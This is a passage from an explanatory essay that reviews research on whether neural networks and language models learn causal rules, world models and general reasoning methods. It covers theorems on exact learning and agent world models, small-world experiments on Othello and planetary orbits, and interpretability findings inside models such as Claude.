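The evidence in the first of these papers was mixed. GPT-3 correctly answered 11 of 15 abstract questions, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. It began to fail when the chain reached six variables, which suggests that it had no general rule. But renaming the variables did not make its answers worse, which is hard to explain if it was only reciting particular facts. It also answered that a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, but gave the right answer when the question began by attributing this view to "most people". GPT-3 dates from 2020, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

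The charge of parroting also applies to much of human knowledge. Hardly anyone who believes that altitude makes mountain air colder has checked the direction of cause and effect.

Besides stating causal facts, text records experiments. Suppose the control panel has a maintenance log, and some entries are from days when a technician forced lamp X on. To predict those entries well, a model has to give Y the probability it has when X is forced on. Laboratory reports, clinical trials, repair manuals and complaints about pressing the wrong button also describe the results of interventions. Predicting such text is still ordinary prediction, but the text contains second-rung information about the world, so the theorem does not rule out a model learning it.

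Pearl replies that a language model which answers causal questions correctly is summarising world models made by people, rather than any it found itself by studying the environment. This describes the altitude case well. But it considerably narrows his criticism, from the claim that such systems cannot answer causal questions to the claim that they cannot discover causes nobody has written down. The narrower claim matters for hypothesis formation, and the theorem neither proves nor refutes it.

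Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models get even first-rung probabilities right, using ten sets of American statistics on subjects including health, work, spending and crime. For instance, they asked whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and compared the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" with a national survey. The models did poorly overall. Plečko and colleagues point out that a model with the wrong first-rung probabilities can still be wrong about interventions, even if its causal assumptions are correct.

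But the lack of a guarantee does not prove a lack of ability. A doctor can know that insulin lowers blood sugar without knowing what share of 45-year-old women of a certain weight have diabetes. Errors in such population figures mostly worsen answers that depend on the size of an effect in a population.

A system can also get second-rung data by acting, as Xia and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A programming agent that changes a line of code and reruns the tests is doing an experiment. Suppose an agent in the lamp example forces X on ten times and Y comes on nine times. This result has a probability of 39% if X drives Y and about 1% if it does not, a likelihood ratio of about 40. From these ten trials, the agent would learn something about the wiring that it could never learn by watching. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against passive learning from measurements but a weak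 one against systems that read about or run experiments.

### Right on average and right every time

Deduction faces a different difficulty. Prediction loss is an average, and a proof with one false step is not a proof. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, a paper from Google DeepMind, compare two objectives. Let ℓ(x) be 1 if the system gets the question x wrong and 0 if it gets it right:

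- Statistical learning tries to minimise the average of ℓ(x) over questions drawn from the same source as the training data.
- Exact learning tries to minimise the largest value of ℓ(x) over all possible questions.

The worst-case loss is 0 only if the system never makes a mistake. It can still be 1 when the average loss is tiny.

György and colleagues give an example with a very simple rule. A learner sees labelled pairs of whole numbers, each number written with m binary digits. The label is "yes" if the first number is at least as large as the second. This rule is linear because it can be checked by adding up the digits with suitable positive and negative weights and seeing whether the total is below zero. But "strictly larger than" is also a linear rule, and the two disagree only when the numbers are equal, which has probability 2^(−m) for a random pair.

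With 20-digit binary numbers, ties come up about once in a million pairs, and a learner that has not seen one cannot determine which rule produced the labels. By a general theorem, if two rules disagree on a random example with probability p, then any learner given fewer than 1/(2p) random examples will, for at least one of the rules, have at least a one-in-four chance of choosing wrongly when that rule produced the labels. This threshold is 524,288 examples for 20-digit numbers and over 500 trillion for 50-digit numbers. The number of examples needed for a low average error grows only roughly in proportion to the number of digits, so a learner with the wrong rule would look almost perfect on an ordinary test.

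Marcus's networks failed on odd numbers because their training data contained none. Here the examples come evenly from all possible inputs, but the learner still has to wait a very long time for one that matters.

A learner that happened to favour "at least as large" could get the answer right immediately, so György and colleagues prove a second theorem, for learners with no such preference. Swapping the two numbers in every pair and reversing every label turns "at least as large" into "strictly larger". A learner that treats "yes" and "no" alike, and the two numbers alike, must therefore be equally likely to end up with either rule until it sees a tie. Standard networks with randomly chosen starting weights are such learners, and a similar result applies to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

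A person who saw half a million pairs with no ties could not tell the two rules apart either. People learn such distinctions because somebody says "at least" or deliberately shows them a tie. The theorems cover learning from random labelled examples, whereas a language model that learned what "at least" means in pretraining can be given the rule in words. Well-chosen examples can also greatly reduce the number needed. György and colleagues prove that for one standard method of fitting linear rules, 82 examples are always enough for pairs of 20-digit numbers if a teacher who knows the rule selects them.

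They also show that changing what a network is trained to do can help. Earlier researchers had trained a network to directly answer logic puzzles such as "If frail then grumpy. Frail. Is it grumpy?" It became nearly perfect on one collection but failed on another that followed the same logic but was generated by a different procedure. György and colleagues trained a small transformer to write out each deduction before answering, and it scored 100% on puzzles generated like those in its training and 99.9% on the other kind.

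That is impressive out of distribution, but still not exact. If each step of an argument independently has a 99.9% chance of being right, a thousand-step argument has only a 37% chance of being sound. More training of the same kind may not remove the last errors. György and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Van den Broeck in which a transformer started with weights that solved a logic problem perfectly, and training it to predict the next token on examples of that problem could make it worse.

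A lack of exactness is very weak evidence that a system reasons worse than a person, because people also fail the exact standard for reasoning. Accountants make mistakes in sums, and mathematicians publish proofs with errors in them. Exactness measures reliability, which an engineer may well want from a machine that does a billion deductions a day. György and colleagues argue mostly on grounds of reliability, and they concede that continuing with present methods might remove the machines' mistakes for most practical purposes.

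### Outside checkers

People make long deductions more reliable by writing down the steps and having somebody check them. A language model that makes mistakes can likewise produce sound proofs if it works with a proof checker, a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. The model suggests the steps, and György and colleagues note that bad suggestions waste time but cannot make the checker accept a false proof.

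The remaining weak point is translating the question into the formal language the checker uses. If a tax rule applies to incomes of "at least" £10,000 and the model translates this as "more than", the checker will certify a valid proof about the wrong rule. According to György and colleagues, one system from 2025 translated mathematical statements correctly 76% of the time on material like its training data and 46% of the time on other material. Those figures will have dated quickly, but the problem remains because no checker can compare a formal statement with what somebody meant.

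Automated checkers can make reasoning exact in mathematics, games and software with a precise specification, provided the statement being checked is the right one. They help much less when an argument's premises are in doubt, such as whether a fossil is as old as its finder says. People have no exact method for those arguments either, so machine and human reasoning have to be compared there by how often each is right.

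### What a capable agent must contain

The theorems about exact learning derive limits on a system from how it is trained, while another group of theorems shows what a system must have learned, given what it can do. This second group addresses an old dispute in robotics over whether intelligent behaviour needs an internal picture of the world. Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that it does not, because the world is its own best model and a robot can always look at it.

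*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a model of its environment. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, that its rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives goals of up to n stages, such as reaching one state, then performing an action, then reaching another. For each goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have.

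From the choices of such an agent, an observer can calculate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another. The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a stiff door opens on 70% of pushes. The observer gives a robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can wave, and then the door must open on at most k of the next 50 pushes, or it can nod, and then the door must open on more than k. A competent robot nods when k is 20 and waves when k is 45. It switches at about 35, which is 70% of 50, so the observer can estimate the probability from the robot's choices, whether or not anyone programmed the robot to store it.

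With a δ of 0.1, the formula gives an error of at most 0.07 in this case for goals of up to 101 stages, and at most 0.007 for goals of up to 10,001 stages. Repeating the estimate for every state and action yields a complete set of rules for simulating the environment, which Richens and colleagues call a world model.

They tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem did not strictly apply to them. The recovered model still became more accurate, at about the rate in the formula, as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

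Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that only has to get the next state right can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities of moving between states can be inferred from its choices. A model of the environment becomes necessary when the agent has to plan over many stages.

An earlier theorem deals with changes in the environment instead of changes in the goal. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that still make good decisions after somebody interferes with any of the variables in the environment, as long as they know what the interference was. They prove that in almost every environment, such an agent must have learned which variables affect which, and how strongly. If its decisions are only nearly optimal, the causal model recovered from them is only nearly right and may leave out weak causes. Their example is a doctor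 who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment, and who must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms to keep making good decisions without a period of trial and error.

In 2026, researchers relaxed several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that an agent cannot avoid having a world model by choosing its actions partly at random, though the estimate of that model becomes less precise. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes good performance on average instead of on every goal, which is closer to what anyone can measure.

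Nayebi also proves that agents that see only part of their surroundings need a certain kind of memory. For example, if two corridors look identical but lead to different places, an agent that cannot remember which one it entered must often go wrong in one of them. He finds that an agent's choices reveal what would follow from each action but do not, in general, determine counterfactuals, so even a perfect record on these goals reaches only the second rung of Pearl's ladder.

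Given these results, a sceptic who accepts that a system succeeds across a wide enough range of long tasks can no longer claim that it has only picked up surface patterns. However, "contain" here means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it to plan, and an enormous table listing the right action for every goal would also contain it in this sense.

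More importantly, the theorems do not imply that training a network to predict will produce such an agent. Anyone who can find the quickest route between any two places in a city must know its layout, but a person won't necessarily learn the layout by taking the same bus to work every day. Richens and Everitt write of their own theorem that training on many environments rewards a causal model, but that an agent cannot learn one if its data do not determine it. An agent that had only watched the two lamps could not become robust in their sense, whatever its size, because everything it had seen would be consistent with either wiring.

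Pretraining does not obviously meet the conditions. It scores a language model on predicting one token at a time, in text like the text it has already seen, and sets it no goals. Later reinforcement learning on long tasks comes closer, but no theorem establishes how widely the resulting systems succeed, so that has to be measured. Nayebi adds that performing well requires an agent to make only the distinctions that its tasks test. A network trained on planetary orbits may therefore predict them very accurately without learning a law of gravitation, if none of the orbits it had to predict required one.

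## Experiments on small networks trained on worlds with known rules

Researchers can't easily check whether a language model has learned the rules behind its data, because nobody can write down the rules behind text from the web. Instead, they build a small artificial world whose rules they know, such as a board game or a simulated solar system. They generate millions of sequences from it, train a network only to predict what comes next, and then test whether the network has learned the rules or some simpler way of predicting.

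### A game board inside a network

The best-known early case is Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and turn over any opposing discs caught in a line between two of their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C4 or H6, encoded as arbitrary words. Nothing in the data indicated that there was a board or that there were two colours. On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Another network, trained without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so memorising games does not explain the result.

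Li and colleagues then looked for the board with a probe, a small separate classifier trained to identify what is on each square from the network's internal numbers. In the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. They also changed the internal numbers until the probe's output for one disc switched to the opposite colour, then let the network continue. Over 1,000 cases, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors when checked against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the change. The intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. The network was therefore using its internal representation of the board to make its predictions.

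Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. With those labels, a much simpler probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. They also found that late in the game the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it probably used shortcuts too. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and found similar board features in all of them.

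This is good evidence that training on prediction can produce more than a list of which items tend to follow which. But a board position is a state of the world, and a network could track it without having anything like a law.

### Orbits without gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts as well as Johannes Kepler has also learned the underlying law, as Isaac Newton did. Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which is enough to predict where they will be. Newton later found the force that produces the ellipses and much else.

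Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions at regular intervals, which gave 20 billion tokens. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position. Its R² (the share of the variation its predictions account for) was above 0.9999 on new solar systems.

Newton's law makes the force between a planet and its star proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network (trained it a little further on a new task) to predict this force. When they trained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the size of the force in 9,000 other systems and ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions for new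 systems. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out the distance. As a control, they gave a very simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

I would not conclude that the network contained five laws of gravity.

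All five formulas came from the same fine-tuned network, and a formula search run on answers that follow no simple law will produce a different meaningless formula for each sample. The experiment shows that the network's answers did not follow Newton's law. A second network, trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses, did no better.

### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It measures how a network extrapolates when it learns something new from a few examples. Their simplest world, a lattice, is a row of up to five positions. A marker starts at position 1, and each token moves it left, moves it right or leaves it where it is. "Right, right, left" and "stay, right" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The test runs as follows:

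1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on 100 sequences, each labelled according to the state it leads to.
3. Record the copy's answers for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of sequences across all the copies.

A network respects states if two sequences that lead to the same state get the same answer. It distinguishes states if sequences that lead to different states tend to get different answers. Both scores matter, because a network that gave every sequence the same answer would respect states perfectly but distinguish none. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

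| World and network | Respecting states, before and after pretraining | Distinguishing states, before and after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Five-position lattice, transformer | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.74, 0.68 |
| Five-position lattice, LSTM | 0.46, 0.78 | 0.72, 0.92 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.71, 0.70 | 0.84, 0.62 |

An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. After pretraining, all these networks nearly always predicted legal moves. But after training on 20 million games of Othello, the transformer was no better than before at respecting the board, and worse at distinguishing one board from another. On the lattice, scores fell as the number of positions rose from two to five, and the transformer did worse than the other designs.

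Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. In the lattice, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three moves, and in Othello two different boards can have identical legal moves. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different ones. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the true one. The network had kept enough information about the board for the task it was trained on, as one would expect from Nayebi's theorem.

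### Why the two methods disagree

An ordinary probe, which looks for specific information, finds an accurate Othello board inside the network. The inductive bias probe, which tests what the network relies on when it has to learn something new, finds little sign that it relies on the board. Both results can be right, because a network that represents the board may also represent the order of the moves and the list of legal moves, and any of these could shape its answers.

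The network's representation of the board may also be less systematic than the first results suggested. Vafa and colleagues cite later work that analysed an Othello network and found a "bag of heuristics". One rule applied when a player had just taken A4 and both B4 and C4 were occupied. It marked B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's, but did not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Many such rules, correcting one another's errors, can represent the board almost perfectly without any general procedure for turning over discs.

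But the inductive bias probe is a harsh test, because it gives whole boards random labels, whereas most useful questions about a board depend on its squares. A network that records the squares separately would tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, which would lower its score. Vafa and colleagues also tested a more natural task, deciding which colour had more discs. The pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and an untrained one 75.4%, so the pretrained one had learned something about the board that it could reuse.

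The same disagreement has since arisen over the orbits. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the experiment but kept the network's weights fixed and trained only a linear probe to read off the force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe on the raw positions. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. They argue that fine-tuning overwrites the physics it is supposed to measure, and they attribute this to narrow data, since every star in their fine-tuning set had the same mass.

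Narrow data can't be the whole explanation, because the nonsensical formulas came from fine-tuning on systems whose stars varied in mass. Internò and colleagues also overstate their success a little. The formula they extracted was 1/r² plus a leftover term involving the distance and the star's mass, but in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r². And if a network stops representing force as soon as someone trains it to output forces, then what it had learned helped little with a closely related task, which was the original criticism.

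Ordinary probes have a blind spot as well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, built a model of a pole balanced on a cart that recorded the current state perfectly but had errors in its rule for the next state. A probe read the state perfectly and gave no hint that the rule was wrong. They also tested agents that had learned to control simple simulated devices from images. Some earned high rewards although their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers removed the parts of one agent trained on reward and planned with its learned rules of motion alone, its performance on two of the three devices fell sharply. (This is compatible with the theorems about agents and world models, which concern agents that succeed at a wide range of goals.)

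### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the orbit network had failed and found a fault in how its data were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. At the start of training, the network's internal codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than its codes for distant ones, so it had to learn from the data which bins were close together, and it only partly did. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the true coordinates from these codes after training, the R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such errors make it harder for a network to learn the law of gravity, because the force depends on distance.

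They studied the problem in a simpler world of points moving back and forth along a line. The error in the learned map, measured as 1 − R², was roughly

0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and it takes about 2.2 times as much data to undo the damage. At the largest scales, extra data helped less than this.

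The obvious remedy is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but Vafa and colleagues had found that this made predictions worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that build up when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted orbit takes the planet into the sun or off into space. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates beat bins at every amount of data they tried.

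The resulting network still did not use Newton's approach. When its input was 100 past positions, it used Kepler's, fitting a curve to those positions and continuing it. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9.

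The mathematics of motion makes this less mysterious. If a planet's positions at equal time steps are r₀, r₁ and r₂, and a is its acceleration at r₁, then for a short time step Δt

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + a(Δt)²

The first two terms give the planet's position if it continued in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term adds the effect of gravity. A network that is given only r₀ and r₁ can't fit an ellipse to a long history of positions. Almost all it has left to learn is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

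### How much the designers supplied

Optimists can fairly point out that none of these changes involves gravity. They amount to assuming that space is continuous, that measurements contain small errors, and that the immediate past determines what happens next. People presumably make similar assumptions when they study the sky. With these assumptions, an ordinary transformer trained only on prediction came to represent a force that nobody had labelled for it during training.

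However, Liu and colleagues chose a window of two positions because they knew that Newton's equations need two. Their simulated sun always had the same mass. With stars of different masses, as in the original experiment, the same two positions could lead to different third positions, so two would not be enough. Their network learned how the force changes with distance but did not have to learn how it depends on the star's mass.

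The network with the long window predicted orbits more accurately, which is a bigger problem for the optimists. Someone choosing between the two networks by prediction error would have picked the Keplerian one. To prefer the Newtonian one, they would have needed another criterion, such as simplicity or success in unfamiliar conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in such conditions, but they did not run the inductive bias probe on either network.

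A follow-up, Guo and Liu's *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), gives a clearer case of networks working out rules absent from their training. It used grids of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its present colour and on how many of its eight neighbours are black. Guo and Liu kept half of the 262,144 possible rules of this kind out of training. They then gave a network eight frames produced by one of these held-out rules and had it predict the next eight.

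A standard image-processing network got 96.3% of cells right but completed only 18.9% of the sequences without an error. A small transformer completed 25.8%, and one with about 40 times as many weights completed 52.7%. Guo and Liu then attached to each cell a copy of its neighbourhood in the previous frame, which put each situation next to its outcome. With that change, the small transformer completed 99.9%.

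The network inferred a rule absent from its training from only eight frames, which is real induction, and arranging the evidence better helped far more than enlarging the network. But the people who chose the arrangement already knew that the rule depended on neighbouring cells one step earlier. In both studies, prediction was enough to find the rule once researchers had narrowed down where to look, which is a large part of forming a hypothesis.

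### From small worlds to large models

Small experiments can refute general claims. The Othello network refutes the claim that next-token training never produces a model of the world behind the tokens, and the orbit network refutes the claim that a network that predicts very well must have learned the underlying law. Neither result shows how often large language models learn such laws, because they differ from these small networks in ways that could matter a great deal.

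The orbit network was trained on one kind of data for one task. Newton also had to account for falling bodies, the Moon and the tides, so a single law covering all of them was far more useful to him than it would be for a network trained only on orbits. A language model's training data are much more varied, but they include explicit statements of Newton's law. Spare capacity may work against general rules, because a network with millions of weights and only one board game to learn has room for hundreds of local ones. A language model has to fit far more into its weights, which may favour rules that cover many cases.

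The quality of a learned world model can also affect how well a network solves problems after further training. Gupta and Leslie (2025), in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, trained transformers on Rubik's Cube and also trained some of them to predict the state of the cube. Those networks had more accurate internal states and gained more from later reinforcement learning, especially on harder positions. Here again, though, people had specified what the state was.

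Vafa and colleagues ran a small test directly on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three large reasoning models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting a sun but called the forces only "outcomes". Masses are constant within a solar system, so anyone who guessed that the outcomes were gravitational forces could have worked out every missing value from a single known one and the distances. Most of the answers were poor, although all three models can recite the law of gravitation. The test covered only five solar systems, and some of the errors may have come from having to write out 450 numbers for each.

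## What has been found inside trained networks

A language model that gives a right answer may have worked it out or memorised it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to tell which by reading the numbers inside a trained network and then changing them.

### How to read a network

While a language model processes a token, it keeps a long list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. Neurons do much of the adding. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, multiplies its own fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the shared list. A concept such as Texas may correspond to one neuron or to a direction, which is a pattern across the whole shared list that many neurons contribute to.

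To find out what a neuron or direction stands for, researchers collect the passages of text in which it is most active and look for what the passages share. This shows only a correlation, so researchers also intervene, as they did on the Othello network's internal board. They suppress the neuron or direction, or replace it with another concept, and check whether the output changes as expected.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this approach to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a substitute for the model's neurons, made of 30 million "features". Few features are active at once, and many match a recognisable concept. For each prompt, the researchers traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. These traces describe the substitute, so the researchers tested them by changing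 the corresponding activity in the original model.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They also chose the prompts and published the successes. Their examples show that certain mechanisms exist in the model, but not how often it uses them.

### Neurons as detectors

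The cat detector of 2012 was a single unit that appeared to detect only cats. Later networks looked messier, and one well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neuron, which they called superposition. This is why Lindsey and colleagues worked with learned features rather than individual neurons.

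Cammarata, one of the researchers who established that view, now rejects it. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

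Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, newer network designs and an earlier misunderstanding of how neurons develop. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy" but is what "diy" stands for. The 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and Cammarata says the estimate changes with the cut-off for weak activations.

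Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) took firmer measurements on a related model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They wrote a short description of each neuron and had another model use it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The predictions were 95% accurate, but the test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

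However, somebody could understand every neuron in a large model and still be unable to follow a single prediction, because so many neurons can contribute to it. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations they measured raised their model's loss by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in 23 models and counted the neurons each one needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. This does not contradict the 90% estimate, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

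### What a category needs beyond a detector

A smoke alarm detects smoke, but nobody would say it has the concept of smoke. A person who has the concept can recognise smoke in a photograph or a French novel, infer that there is a fire, and use the concept to answer new questions.

Even a neuron with one clear job can fall well short of this. Shone and Dunlap describe one that adds "John" to the output both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist, which have only a name in common.

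Some representations are shared across languages. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the shared part of the mechanism, 20 were active in all three languages. The researchers then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in whichever language it was using.

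*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, tests whether a single representation can serve many purposes. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated a direction that tends, on average over a thousand texts, to make the model produce that word now or later. They then swapped the direction for France with the one for China while the model completed sentences about France, and this one swap changed the capital, language and continent to China's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the model may not handle every category this way.

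In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The direction for Spanish was active during both tasks, so merely detecting it would not have shown which task depended on it. The model evidently handles Spanish differently when writing it than when answering questions about it.

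### A two-step inference

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" more probable. A model that had only memorised the sentence would not need to represent Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, and the model named other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland made it answer "Sacramento".

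The strongest evidence that the model inferred the answer comes from replacing its internal representation of Texas with one of California. Its answer changed to "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. A memorised sentence about Dallas would not have produced that answer, so the model must have been looking up the capital of whichever state its internal activity represented. It also used a memorised shortcut, a direct link from Dallas to Austin, alongside this inference.

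The 2026 paper repeated the test on 50 two-step prompts. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the model's internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on each of two larger models. The direction for "spider" might already contain a little of the answer "8", in which case the swap would work without any inference. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then finds the number of legs.

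They also removed the most active of these directions at every token. With the most severe removal, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Two-step inference therefore relies on directions that much of the model's other work does not need.

All of this is deduction from facts that were very probably in the training data. Lindsey and colleagues studied a case closer to abduction, in which the model read a patient's symptoms and had to suggest what to ask next. They call the symptoms "textbook" and the likely diagnosis clear-cut, so at most the model had to select a known hypothesis, not generate a new one.

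### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected a model trained to predict one word at a time to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line.

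When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it, since the "rabbit" features helped produce "like" in "like a starving rabbit". In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. In the poem where they compared positions, such changes had an effect only at the line break.

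The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their features missed some plans. Planning a word one line ahead is also much simpler than outlining a proof. Still, the experiments show that a system trained to predict the next word can plan beyond it, contrary to a common inference.

### Addition on a clock face

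The best-known case of a network finding a mathematical method dates from 2023 and involves modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like hours, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. Ziming Liu and colleagues had found that small transformers trained on such sums learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle. Neel Nanda and colleagues then worked out the procedure by which the networks used the circle, now called the Clock algorithm.

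Each number a becomes an angle. On a 12-hour clock, the angle is 30° × a, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two of them with the standard identities:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

Here the cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the sine is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87, so the angle is 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but the neighbouring answers, 1 and 3, score only slightly less, at 0.87. Adding the scores from a second circle, on which the angles grow five times as fast, gives the right answer a total of 2 and the best wrong answer a total of 1. The trained networks used several circles in this way.

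The networks were given pairs of numbers with their sums, but no trigonometry, and the method they learned also worked for pairs they had not seen. However, other researchers found that some networks of similar design solved the same problem by a different procedure, which the researchers named Pizza. Correct answers on new sums therefore show that a network has some general method, but they do not show which method it is.

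### Rules of thumb

Large language models do ordinary addition less elegantly. Lindsey and colleagues traced 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found two calculations running in parallel. One gave a rough estimate of the sum, near 92. The other gave the last digit, 5, from a memorised table of what numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to. Together they produced the answer, 95.

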